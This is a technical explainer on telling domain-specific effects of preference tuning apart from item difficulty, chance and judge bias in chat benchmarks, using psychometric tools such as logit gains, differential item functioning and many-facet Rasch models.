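# Separating domain-specific effects of preference tuning from item difficulty with psychometric models

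## Why a gain that differs by category is hard to interpret

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers often check its effect with a chat benchmark, a fixed set of questions whose answers are scored by a person or another AI model. Some benchmarks sort their questions into categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. After tuning, scores often rise a lot in some categories and hardly at all in others.

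Such a chart may mean that tuning helped writing and did little for mathematics. It can also arise if tuning helped equally in every category but the mathematics questions were too hard to show it, or if tuning had no effect and the differences came from chance on ten questions. Educational testing has long faced a version of this problem, whenever two groups of pupils do unequally well on different parts of an exam. Its statistical methods, known as psychometrics, can be applied to language models with some care.

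### What preference tuning optimises

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. At this stage it can continue a document but does not reliably do what a user asks. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual next steps. Developers start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the next token in example prompts paired with good answers. They then use preference data, where each record holds a prompt, a preferred answer and a dispreferred one.

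Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) point out in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that matching an example token by token is only an indirect proxy for qualities of a whole response, such as being helpful or true. Preference methods instead target the response as a whole.

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its model GPT-3, is the standard early example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors. The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts with example answers. For a further 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine model answers each. From the rankings the team trained a reward model, a separate network that gives any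 answer a single number, such that the difference between two answers' numbers predicts the log odds that a labeller prefers one to the other. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to maximise, on average over prompts x and its own answers y,

reward(x, y) − β · log [ π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability of answer y under the model being trained, π_SFT(y|x) is its probability under the supervised model, and β controls how strongly training penalizes divergence from the supervised model. Without the second term, training would tend to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

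*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which skips reinforcement learning and the separate reward model. It trains directly on the preference pairs with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. This raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a frozen reference model. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the reference model builds in the limit on drift that RLHF imposes as an explicit penalty. With either method, developers can use an AI system's judgements instead of people's.

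Both objectives optimise one quantity, preference, averaged over whatever prompts the developers collected, with no separate term for mathematics or writing. Those prompts may not be balanced across domains. Contractors labelled 45.6% of the prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model as generation and 11.2% as brainstorming, but only 3.5% as classification and 1.9% as extraction. Such tuning may well help most with the tasks that are most common in the data, so a real difference between domains is a plausible hypothesis.

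### The benchmarks

MT-Bench is the benchmark with the clearest categories. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced its 80 handwritten questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, STEM, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has two turns. For example, one writing question calls for a travel post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 scores each turn from 1 to 10, and a model's overall result is the average over all 160 turns. Each category score is therefore an average of twenty scores from ten conversations.

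The same paper contains an early example of an uneven chart, which compares LLaMA-13B, a model with no fine-tuning, with Vicuna-13B, a version of it fine-tuned on users' chatbot conversations. The average win rate against other models rose from 6.8% to 47.0% in STEM but only from 7.5% to 18.0% in mathematics. Vicuna's fine-tuning was supervised, so the uneven gain is not an effect of preference tuning, but the problem of interpretation is the same.

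Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard because existing benchmarks were poor at separating strong models. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* describes how they started with 200,000 prompts from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare anonymous models. They grouped the prompts into 4,000 topics, had GPT-4 Turbo count how many of seven desirable qualities each prompt had (complexity and specificity among them), and discarded the low scorers. They then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics, 500 in all. A judge model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with the order swapped.

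To measure Arena-Hard's improvement over MT-Bench, Li and colleagues counted how many pairs of twenty leading models of the time had confidence intervals that did not overlap. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the pairs and MT-Bench 22.6%. MT-Bench's figure is based on all 80 of its questions, so the ten questions in a single category can't be expected to separate many pairs.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into a public demo of the Alpaca model. A GPT-4 Turbo judge gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer to one from a GPT-4 Turbo baseline, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added a regression that corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Although the leaderboard reports a single number per model, the regression also has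 a term for the difficulty of each instruction, because models do not perform uniformly across instructions. The baseline might, for example, be much better at coding than at anything else.

All three remain in use in 2026, mainly for open models of modest size. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) tested eight such models on all three and on Arena-Hard v2.0. Version 2.0 was the hardest English benchmark for every model. The best of the eight, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 0.81 on the original Arena-Hard and 0.50 on v2.0. MT-Bench distinguished between model sizes in the Qwen3.5 family less clearly than the other English benchmarks did. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also uses v2.0 to evaluate newly tuned models, and reports separate results for the benchmark's 500 hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts.

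The strongest models already score near the top of the older test sets, which leaves little room to measure improvement. GPT-4 averaged 8.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench in 2023. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it no longer reliably separates the top models, and found saturation in nearly half of the 60 they examined, more often in older ones. Developers respond by switching to harder tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that reports on frontier models now often omit MMLU and MATH-500, tests of knowledge and mathematics, in favour of tests such as GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes the same pattern and cites LiveBench, which uses recent questions and objective scoring to depend less on AI judges. These newer tests do not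 directly replace tests of open-ended chat, for which the closest successor is Arena-Hard v2.0.

The MT-Bench benchmark is old but still useful for psychometric work, which requires every model's result on every question. AIMS's *MT-Bench*, a data page from a Stanford laboratory, lists GPT-4's ratings of 34 chat models on the benchmark's 80 conversations.

### The alignment tax

Many people who see an uneven chart already expect tuning to weaken some of a model's capabilities, an effect usually called the "alignment tax". In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) described a general concern that aligned models may be weaker than raw ones, and tested it without any preference tuning. They compared models' performance with and without a long prompt containing fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two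 tests of Python programming, the smaller models did worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, performance fell slightly with the prompt, with no clear dependence on model size.

The first well-known losses from preference tuning itself came with InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues found that it scored lower than GPT-3 on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, and French-to-English translation. They then mixed updates on the original pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, which reduced the losses on all of these tests. The resulting model outscored GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lagged on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Raising the KL penalty coefficient β worked less well, because it reduced reward considerably and never fully restored performance on DROP and SQuAD. These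 results come from models of the GPT-3 generation, and newer models need to be tested separately.

### Three explanations for one chart

Suppose a model answers ten questions in each of three categories before and after tuning, and a judge passes or fails each answer. The numbers are invented.

| Category | Passed before | Passed after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 5 | 8 | +3 |
| Humanities | 9 | 10 | +1 |
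| Mathematics | 0 | 1 | +1 |

**A real domain effect.** The tuning may have done more for writing than for the other two subjects, perhaps because the preference data was mostly writing prompts. In that case, writing would still gain the most if all thirty questions were equally hard.

**Item difficulty.** Suppose instead that tuning multiplied the odds of success by four on every question. Writing goes from odds of 1:1 to 4:1, or from 5 correct answers in ten to 8. Humanities goes from 9:1 to 36:1, or from 9 in ten to 9.7. If mathematics starts at 1:39, it ends at 4:39, just under 1 in ten. Rounded to whole questions, these results match the table exactly, even though tuning had the same effect on the odds everywhere. The gains differ because the humanities questions left little room for improvement and the mathematics questions were too hard.

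In the Vicuna figures, the win rate rose by 24.6 percentage points in writing (from 15.1% to 39.7%) and by 10.5 in mathematics. The two gains are much closer in odds, which rose by factors of 3.7 and 2.7. But switching to odds widens coding's lead over both, because its rise from 2.1% to 36.9% multiplies the odds by about 27. Li and colleagues offer more direct evidence that the choice of questions affects the measured gap between models. They compared three fixed pairs of models on prompts with different quality scores, and the models in each pair became easier to separate as the scores went up.

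Chance alone can produce a large gain in one category. Suppose the tuning did nothing, and the model has a 65% chance of passing any writing question both before and after. In about one comparison in eight, it will still pass at least three more of the ten questions after tuning than before. With eight such categories, at least one will show a gain that large nearly two-thirds of the time. Chance is also enough to explain the one-question gains in the other rows.

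The three can occur together, and they call for different remedies. Adding questions of the same kind reduces the role of chance but does not address difficulty. A thousand mathematics questions that are all too hard for the model will give a precise estimate of almost no gain. A fall is more informative than a small rise. If tuning improves one general ability, hard or easy questions can shrink the gain in a category to nearly nothing, but they cannot turn it into a loss. The InstructGPT regressions are therefore better evidence of an uneven effect than a category with no change would be, as long as they exceed the noise.

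### Ability, difficulty and differential item functioning

The terms for separating these explanations come from school tests. An item is one question and the rule for marking it. Ability is how strong a pupil is in what the test measures, and an item's difficulty is the ability a pupil needs for an even chance of getting it right. Nobody observes either directly. A mark of six out of ten may come from a weak pupil with an easy paper or a strong pupil with a hard one.

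Suppose pupils from two schools sit the same mathematics exam, and the first school teaches an extra hour of mathematics a day. Its pupils do better on nearly every question. Psychometricians call this "impact", a difference between the groups in the ability itself rather than a flaw in the questions. Now suppose one arithmetic question relies on the scoring rules of cricket, which only the second school plays. Among pupils who are equally good at mathematics overall, those from the second school get it right more often. This is differential item functioning (DIF), a difference between groups that remains on an item after matching on ability. Impact and DIF can occur separately or together, so the first school can be well ahead on the exam but behind on the cricket question.

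*Validity*, an AIMS textbook chapter from the same Stanford laboratory, explains that for language models the groups may be model families, architectures or training methods. Here the groups are untuned and tuned models, and an item is a benchmark question together with its scoring rule, including any AI judge. If difficulty accounts for the invented table, the table contains impact and no DIF. A real domain effect means that writing items as a group are easier for tuned models than for untuned models of the same overall ability. If only one writing item in ten is easier in this way, perhaps because tuning taught the model to obey a particular formatting request, the finding applies mainly to that item, not to writing in general.

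The AIMS chapter lists DIF among the threats to a test's validity, because an item with DIF may measure something other than the ability of interest. One of its exercises, though, raises the possibility that DIF reflects a genuine group difference that the benchmark should capture. An examiner will probably delete the cricket question, but for someone studying preference tuning, its DIF may be the effect they were looking for. They have to work out whether it comes from the subject, the wording or the judge.

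The order of the work matters because early mistakes carry through to the end. An analyst first chooses which models to compare and how to prompt them. If two models differ in more than the tuning step, comparing them cannot isolate its effect. After scoring the responses, the analyst measures how much category scores move when nothing has changed, which sets the smallest effect worth looking for. An item response model can then separate ability from difficulty. Next, the analyst tests single items for differential item functioning (DIF) and checks whether matching on one overall ability is good enough or whether the benchmark measures several. It makes sense to estimate a domain effect and its margin of error, and to work out how many items and models a convincing answer would need, only after these steps.

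## Choosing the models, the prompts and the effect to estimate

Before collecting data, an analyst has to decide which effect to estimate, which models to compare and how to prompt them, because no statistical model can separate two causes that always occur together.

### The effect to estimate

When a chart shows uneven changes across categories, the useful question is whether mathematics improved more than the average category, and on what scale. An improvement in mathematics is not enough to show an effect specific to mathematics, because tuning that makes a model better at everything improves mathematics too.

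The natural scale is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of success. If tuning multiplies the odds by the same factor on every question, as in the earlier invented example, every question gains the same number of logits. For a single question i,

effect(i) = logit P(tuned model passes i) − logit P(untuned model passes i)

and for a domain d,

domain effect(d) = average effect in d − average effect over all domains

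where each domain counts equally.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports scores that show how much these definitions matter. Olmo 3 is an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The table compares its 7-billion-parameter Instruct model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and after DPO on four benchmarks, each treated as a domain. MATH and AIME 2024 are mathematics tests, AlpacaEval 2 measures preference in chat, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

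| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | Gain in points | Gain in logits | Domain effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | +14.5 | +0.74 | −0.04 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 23.5 | +16.8 | +1.45 | +0.67 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 | +21.5 | +1.01 | +0.23 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.0 | 18.8 | −1.2 | −0.08 | −0.86 |

MATH rose by 14.5 points, yet its domain effect is almost exactly zero. AlpacaEval gained the most in points and AIME the most in logits. The answer also depends on which domains are in the average: without LiveCodeBench, the domain effect for MATH falls to −0.33. An analyst should therefore fix the list of domains in advance. (Logits of overall percentages, as in this table, only approximate an average over single questions.)

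Measuring gains in logits instead of percentage points can remove most of the difference between domains. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon training recipe that ends with a separate RLHF stage. Over that stage, the win rate on Arena-Hard v2.0 rose by 14.4 points on creative-writing prompts (from 38.6% to 53.0%) and by 6.0 points on hard prompts (from 83.1% to 89.1%). In logits, the gains are much closer, at 0.58 and 0.51, because the hard-prompt score started much nearer its ceiling.

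The average also has to be over a stated set of prompts. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) distinguishes a model's marginal value, its average outcome if the whole target population used it, from its value in a given context. The overall effect of tuning is a difference between two marginal values. Estimating a domain effect requires the values in context, averaged over the prompts in that domain. How well ten handwritten questions represent "mathematics" depends on how well their author chose them.

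### Capability and helpfulness

Capability is whether the model can solve the problem, which a program can often check against a known answer. Helpfulness is whether a person or a judge model prefers the model's answer. The two overlap, since people generally prefer correct answers, but a single training step can raise one and lower the other.

In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before answering, the AlpacaEval score rose from 43.9 to 50.6 between SFT and DPO, while MATH fell from 94.4 to 92.4 and IFEval, a test of obeying precise instructions, fell from 77.9 to 75.9. AIME 2024 rose by five points over the same step, so whether mathematics improved depends on the test. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct, a later reinforcement learning stage on chat, mathematics and code instead raised MATH from 86.6 to 93.4 and lowered AlpacaEval from 69.7 to 59.8.

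The RLHF stage of Rufus-Air changed preference much more than capability. Arena-Hard scores rose, while the three capability scores the team monitored moved by at most 1.3 points. Keeping capability stable required careful data selection. When Chang and colleagues trained on an unfiltered set of preference prompts, coding and instruction following got noticeably worse.

A mathematics score from MT-Bench may rise after tuning because the model solves more problems or because it explains them better, since the judge's rating can reflect both the result and the presentation. An analyst who wants to say that tuning improved mathematical capability needs items with checkable answers.

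### Three ways to compare models

The cleanest comparison is a matched pair of checkpoints from one model, taken just before and just after the preference-tuning step. The two share their architecture, pretraining data and supervised examples, so none of these can explain a difference between them. The pair measures the effect of that step as the developers carried it out, including incidental settings. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a case where one such setting changed the result. Its model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. DPO at first made the model less accurate than its SFT checkpoint, so a matched pair from that run would have suggested that preference tuning harms reasoning. The same recipe did not reduce accuracy in a conventional model, and the team traced the problem to a mechanism that spreads work evenly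 among the experts. Turning it off cut the share of tokens whose first-choice expert changed from 54% to 5%, and DPO then preserved the model's reasoning.

Developers also choose which checkpoint to release. Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates and amounts of preference data, then selected candidates partly by their scores on the evaluation suite. They found that performance peaked at different amounts of data in different domains, so stopping earlier or later would have changed the pattern of domain effects. The mix of training prompts predicted that pattern poorly. For example, adding more coding prompts lowered coding scores.

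The model that a tuning stage starts from also matters. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that a single sequence of stages cannot separate a stage's own effect from what it inherits from earlier stages. It therefore compares five paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by either DPO or the reinforcement learning method GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. This design can show whether DPO has the same effect after different earlier training, which a single released pair of models cannot show.

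Researchers who can train the models themselves can control more. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained two base models with SFT and five preference methods, then scored each resulting model in the domain of its preference data and in a second domain. The base models' scores show why the untuned model is essential. A judge preferred the base Llama-3.1-8B's output to the human reference 45% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts and 16% of the time on summaries of news articles. For OLMo-3-7B the figures were 42% and 39%. Someone who saw only the tuned Llama might attribute the gap between domains to tuning, even though it was already present in the base model.

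An analyst needs many matched pairs from different families to generalise about preference tuning. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied cooperation in repeated games using seven families, each with a base, an SFT and a final checkpoint. They took the difference between stages within each family before averaging across families, which keeps a strong family from dominating the result. This design can show how much the effect of tuning varies between recipes. Its weakness is that the recipes use different methods. Four of the final checkpoints come from DPO, two from RLHF and one from GRPO, which can optimise any reward, including a simple check of the answer. Models in a family also share data and tendencies, so adding more sizes of one model provides less information than adding new families.

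Unmatched groups are the easiest to assemble, since any leaderboard contains tuned and untuned models. But the tuned models may also be newer, larger, or pretrained on more code. DIF methods match models on overall ability, but this removes only part of the problem. If the tuned models were also pretrained on more mathematics, mathematics items will be easier for them than for untuned models of equal overall ability, and this difference would be indistinguishable from a domain effect of tuning. Unmatched models are still useful for estimating item difficulty, but comparing them cannot show that preference tuning caused a difference.

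### Base versus instruct

Many published comparisons instead pair a base model with the "instruct" or "chat" model built from it. The base model has only been pretrained, while the instruct model has typically also had SFT and then preference tuning, so the difference between them is the combined effect of both stages.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, assembled 120 such pairs from 23 families and tested how well each model predicted people's decisions in bargaining and other strategic games. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Such a consistent result is strong evidence that some step after pretraining affects these predictions, but the design cannot show whether SFT or preference tuning was responsible.

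An SFT checkpoint between the base and final models makes it possible to separate the effect of SFT from that of later training. Liu and colleagues measured how much cooperation fell when models could see forty past rounds of a game instead of two. The average fall was about 1 percentage point for base models, 8 after SFT and 11 after the final stage. Comparing only the base and final models would show a change of about 10 points, which could be mistaken for the effect of preference tuning even though about 7 of those points had already appeared at SFT.

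Even a model labeled "base" may have been trained on instruction data, so its training needs checking. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the later part of Olmo 3's pretraining. They also started the Instruct model's SFT from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, so two rounds of supervised tuning separate the Instruct model from the base model.

Several open projects release checkpoints from before and after preference tuning. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the OLMo, Tülu and Zephyr releases below, all of which were free to download in autumn 2026. Liu and colleagues' seven model families include SmolLM2, InternLM2 and Nemotron-Cascade.

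| Pipeline | Parameters | Before → after preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | SFT → DPO |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 7 billion | SFT → DPO |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct | 32 billion | SFT → DPO |
| Tülu 2 | 7 and 13 billion | SFT → DPO |
| Tülu 3 | 8 billion | SFT → DPO |
| Zephyr β | 7 billion | SFT → DPO |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | SFT → DPO |
| InternLM2 | 7 billion | SFT → RLHF |
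| Nemotron-Cascade | 8 billion | SFT → RLHF |
| Instella-MoE | 16 billion | SFT → DPO |

The OLMo and Tülu 3 pipelines continue with reinforcement learning after DPO, so their final "Instruct" releases are the wrong endpoints for a study of DPO. Names can also mislead about the starting checkpoint. InternLM2 has two untuned releases, and its SFT checkpoint started from internlm2-base-7b, not from internlm2-7b, which had additional pretraining.

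### Prompt format as a confound

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed layout called the chat template, which uses special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A base model may never have seen these markers. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports gibberish output from Qwen3-1.7B-Base on chat-formatted prompts.

A common solution is to give each model the format that suits it. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026), tuned models answer a direct question, inside their chat template if they have one, while base models complete a statement. This gives each group a fair chance, but the wording then changes along with the tuning. The alternative is to give every model the same text, as *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) did. It acknowledged that this might handicap the tuned models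 and retested 21 of them with questions in their own templates.

Few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt, helps a base model identify the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three examples raised the accuracy of the base Gemma-2-9B by 20 to 54 points, depending on the dataset. But the model still produced the required numbered steps at most 22% of the time, so any measure that relies on those steps would still favour the tuned model.

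A better approach is to vary the format separately from the model. *As a Language Model* (2026) switches the chat template on and off to separate the effect of a model's weights from that of its format. Shapira and colleagues tested both kinds of model in both formats. Base models won by 9.7 to 1 when each model had its usual format, by 5.0 to 1 when both had plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both had the chat template. Base models therefore win regardless of format, though the size of their advantage may depend on it. The ratios are not exactly comparable, because the rules for excluding unreliable predictions can remove different pairs under each format.

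### A 33-point gap that nearly disappears

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) show how large the problem can be. In January 2026 they compared eight base models, from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, with their instruction-tuned versions. They used Pass@20, which counts a question as passed if any of a model's twenty attempts is right.

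When prompted to reason step by step without examples, the base Llama3-70B scored 90.82% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and the tuned version scored 58.15%, a drop of 32.67 points. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 95.37% and 91.51%, a drop of 3.86 points. For Qwen3-14B, the base model led by 30.70 points without examples, but the tuned model led by 1.21 points with them. Because eight examples restored most of the lost accuracy, tuning is very unlikely to have destroyed a third of a model's ability in school mathematics.

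The team also used MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations in seven categories. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and gave no examples, six of the eight base models beat their tuned versions overall. The table gives the gap for Llama3-70B under three prompts, in percentage points. A negative number means the base model did better.

| MedCalc category | Direct answer | Step by step | One example |
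|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | −23.9 | −4.6 | −7.0 |
| Risk | −32.5 | −14.2 | −39.2 |
| Physical | −43.3 | −7.5 | −12.1 |
| Severity | −26.3 | −16.3 | −27.5 |
| Diagnosis | −46.7 | −16.7 | −41.7 |
| Date | +8.3 | +30.0 | −10.0 |
| Dosage | −22.5 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Overall | −29.9 | −6.8 | −19.1 |

Under the direct prompt, the tuned model appears to have a special weakness in physical calculations, where its gap is 13 points worse than its overall gap. With one example in the prompt, its gap on physical calculations is 7 points better than the overall gap, and its advantage on dates turns into a deficit. The models and questions are the same, so an analyst who tried only one prompt could have reported a domain effect in either direction.

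The study is much weaker as evidence that tuning harms reasoning. The base models used a decoding method that starts each of the twenty attempts with a different token. The tuned models sampled at a temperature of 0.05, so low that their attempts would be nearly identical, and they would therefore benefit much less from Pass@20. The tuned models also had to answer in JSON, a structured data format, while a small helper model extracted the base models' answers from free text. The tables may contain errors too, since the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B have identical step-by-step scores in six of the seven MedCalc categories. Munjal and colleagues make no causal claim about which part of instruction tuning is responsible.

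Other benchmarks give the opposite result. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests knowledge of real-world statistics, the tuned model equalled or beat its base in every model family. On some tasks the base model scored exactly zero and the tuned model scored higher. The base model may have lacked the knowledge, or it may never have given an answer in a usable form.

An SFT checkpoint and its DPO successor largely avoid this problem because both were normally trained on the same chat template and can receive identical prompts. Preference tuning may still change how a model responds to a particular wording, so testing more than one wording is worthwhile.

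### Design checklist

- Write down the domain effect, the list of domains and the scale before running any model.
- Decide whether the outcome is correctness or preference. If both matter, score them separately.
- Compare the checkpoints immediately before and after preference tuning. Add the base model only to measure the contribution of SFT.
- Check the model cards to confirm that the later checkpoint started from the earlier one.
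- Give both checkpoints the same template, instructions, examples, sampling settings and length limit.
- Repeat the comparison with a second reasonable prompt, and treat any domain effect that changes sign as a prompt effect until shown otherwise.
- With several pairs, take the difference within each pair first, and prefer new families to more sizes of the same model.

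## Scoring the answers: judges, rating scales and style

After both checkpoints have answered the same prompts, a program, a person or another language model scores each answer. Any of these scorers can make one category appear to gain more than another even when tuning helped both equally.

### Three kinds of score

A pass/fail check compares an answer with a known result or runs it against tests. It applies the same rule to every model but ignores qualities the rule doesn't test, so a clear derivation with a mistake in the last line scores zero, as nonsense would. A strict matching rule can also fail a correct answer because of its format, as happened in one published study of DPO. Open-ended tasks, such as writing a travel post about Hawaii, have no known result to check against.

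Rating scales, such as MT-Bench's 1 to 10, record degrees of quality. Averaging the ratings treats the step from 5 to 6 as equal to the step from 9 to 10, which may be false. Judges also use the scores differently. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two judges on the same five-point scale, one using all five scores and the other only the top three.

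In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers. A strict judge is strict with both, so severity largely cancels out, but the preference doesn't measure how good either answer is in absolute terms. On the leaderboard in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users can choose "both good" or "both bad", but the ranking model treats either choice as a tie. If the tuned answer is compared directly with the untuned one, the strengths and weaknesses of a fixed baseline no longer affect the result, but a judge's taste for the tuned model's style still does.

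### The many-facet Rasch model

Examiners of school essays differ in strictness too, and psychometricians separate the examiner from the essay with the many-facet Rasch model. A facet is anything that systematically raises or lowers scores. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, use this version for AI judges:

log [ P(score k+1) / P(score k) ] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_k

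- θ is the quality of the answer.
- ρ is the judge's severity. A higher value means lower scores for answers of the same quality.
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion. High marks may be harder to get for factual consistency than for fluency.
- τ_k is the threshold between scores k and k+1. Each step has its own threshold, so the steps need not be equal.

All parameters are in logits, and each equation compares two adjacent scores. If θ is 1.5, ρ is 0.5, δ is 0.2 and τ_k is 0.3, subtracting the last three from θ leaves 0.5. The odds of the higher score over the lower one are then about 1.6 to 1. A judge one logit stricter would lower the odds to about 0.6 to 1.

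Judges have to score overlapping sets of answers. If one judge marks all the writing and another all the mathematics, the model can't separate a judge's strictness from the weakness of the answers. For the same reason, MT-Bench ratings from GPT-4 alone can't be used to estimate how severe GPT-4 is. Estimating its severity requires other judges or humans to rate the same answers.

### A judge that is lenient on writing and strict on mathematics

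The basic model gives each judge one severity for everything. A judge who is generous with writing and harsh on mathematics may therefore look average. An extra term for each combination of judge and category fixes this:

log [ P(score k+1) / P(score k) ] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_k − β(judge, category)

A positive β means the judge is stricter in that category than its overall severity predicts. Suppose Judge A has a β of −2 for writing and +2 for mathematics, and grades answers only as pass or fail. A neutral judge would pass half the untuned model's answers in each category. Tuning then raises quality by one logit in every category.

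| Judge and category | Passed before | Passed after | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral judge, either category | 50% | 73% | +23 | +1 |
| Judge A, writing | 88% | 95% | +7 | +1 |
| Judge A, mathematics | 12% | 27% | +15 | +1 |

In Judge A's scores, the gains from tuning are equal for mathematics and writing when measured in logits, but the mathematics gain is twice as large in percentage points. The logit gains are equal because β is the same before and after tuning and cancels out. It does not cancel if the judge changes between the two runs, or if the judge's leniency depends on something that tuning altered, such as length. An analyst can test for this by letting β differ between tuned and untuned answers. If one judge alone produces the category effect, its terms will differ from the other judges'. This test cannot detect a preference that all the judges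 share, so some human ratings or checkable items are still necessary.

Such terms are often large enough to matter. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine language models rated social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. The researchers fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at values from human ratings, so the remaining terms measured departures from the human scale. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 had a significant term. All nine models gave high scores more readily than expected on the overall hate-speech question, and generally less readily on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. When the researchers instead used terms for the group that a comment targeted, 82 of 126 were significant.

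Sachdeva and Boudol also found disordered thresholds, where a higher step on the scale was easier to reach than a lower one. The violence question had this fault even though the models agreed well on it. Agreement between judges is therefore not enough to show that a rating scale works, and merging neighbouring scores may be necessary.

A judge can also be less predictable in one area than in another. Cong and colleagues had 17 open-weight models, with up to 14 billion parameters, rate 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. They fitted the Rasch model separately to the AI and human ratings, then measured how far the ratings fell from their predicted values. They called a summary hard to judge on a criterion if this gap was above the group's median. For consistency with the source article, 75% of summaries were hard for the AI judges and 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35%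 and 57%. The AI judges struggled most where they had to check facts, so scores for mathematics and extraction are especially suspect.

### Severity, judge versions and halo

The most thorough audit of AI judges with these methods, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), covers essays rather than chat. Sunkavalli preregistered the hypotheses and had twelve models score 977 Portuguese essays from Brazil's school-leaving exam. Each model scored every essay three times on five criteria, for a total between 0 and 1,000. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays that two trained people had already marked.

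Average severity on the Brazilian essays varied by 219 points across the twelve judges, from Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 30 points above the human reference, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 189 below it. All twelve still correlated similarly with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), because a constant offset does not affect correlation. On the English essays, the gap between the most lenient and the strictest judge was 15–33% of the score range, while the two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Repeating the scoring made a judge's average more stable but no more accurate.

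A judge's severity also varied between tasks, differing by as much as 0.84 human standard deviations between the Brazilian and English essays. Language, rubric and type of essay all differed between the two sets, so the cause is unclear. Severity hardly varied across the eight Brazilian essay topics, where the combination of judge and topic explained only 1% of the variance in scores. But MT-Bench's categories differ from each other far more than those topics do, so an analyst should not assume that a judge is equally severe in all of them.

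Newer versions of a judge scored differently in all five comparisons:

| Change of judge | Shift in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

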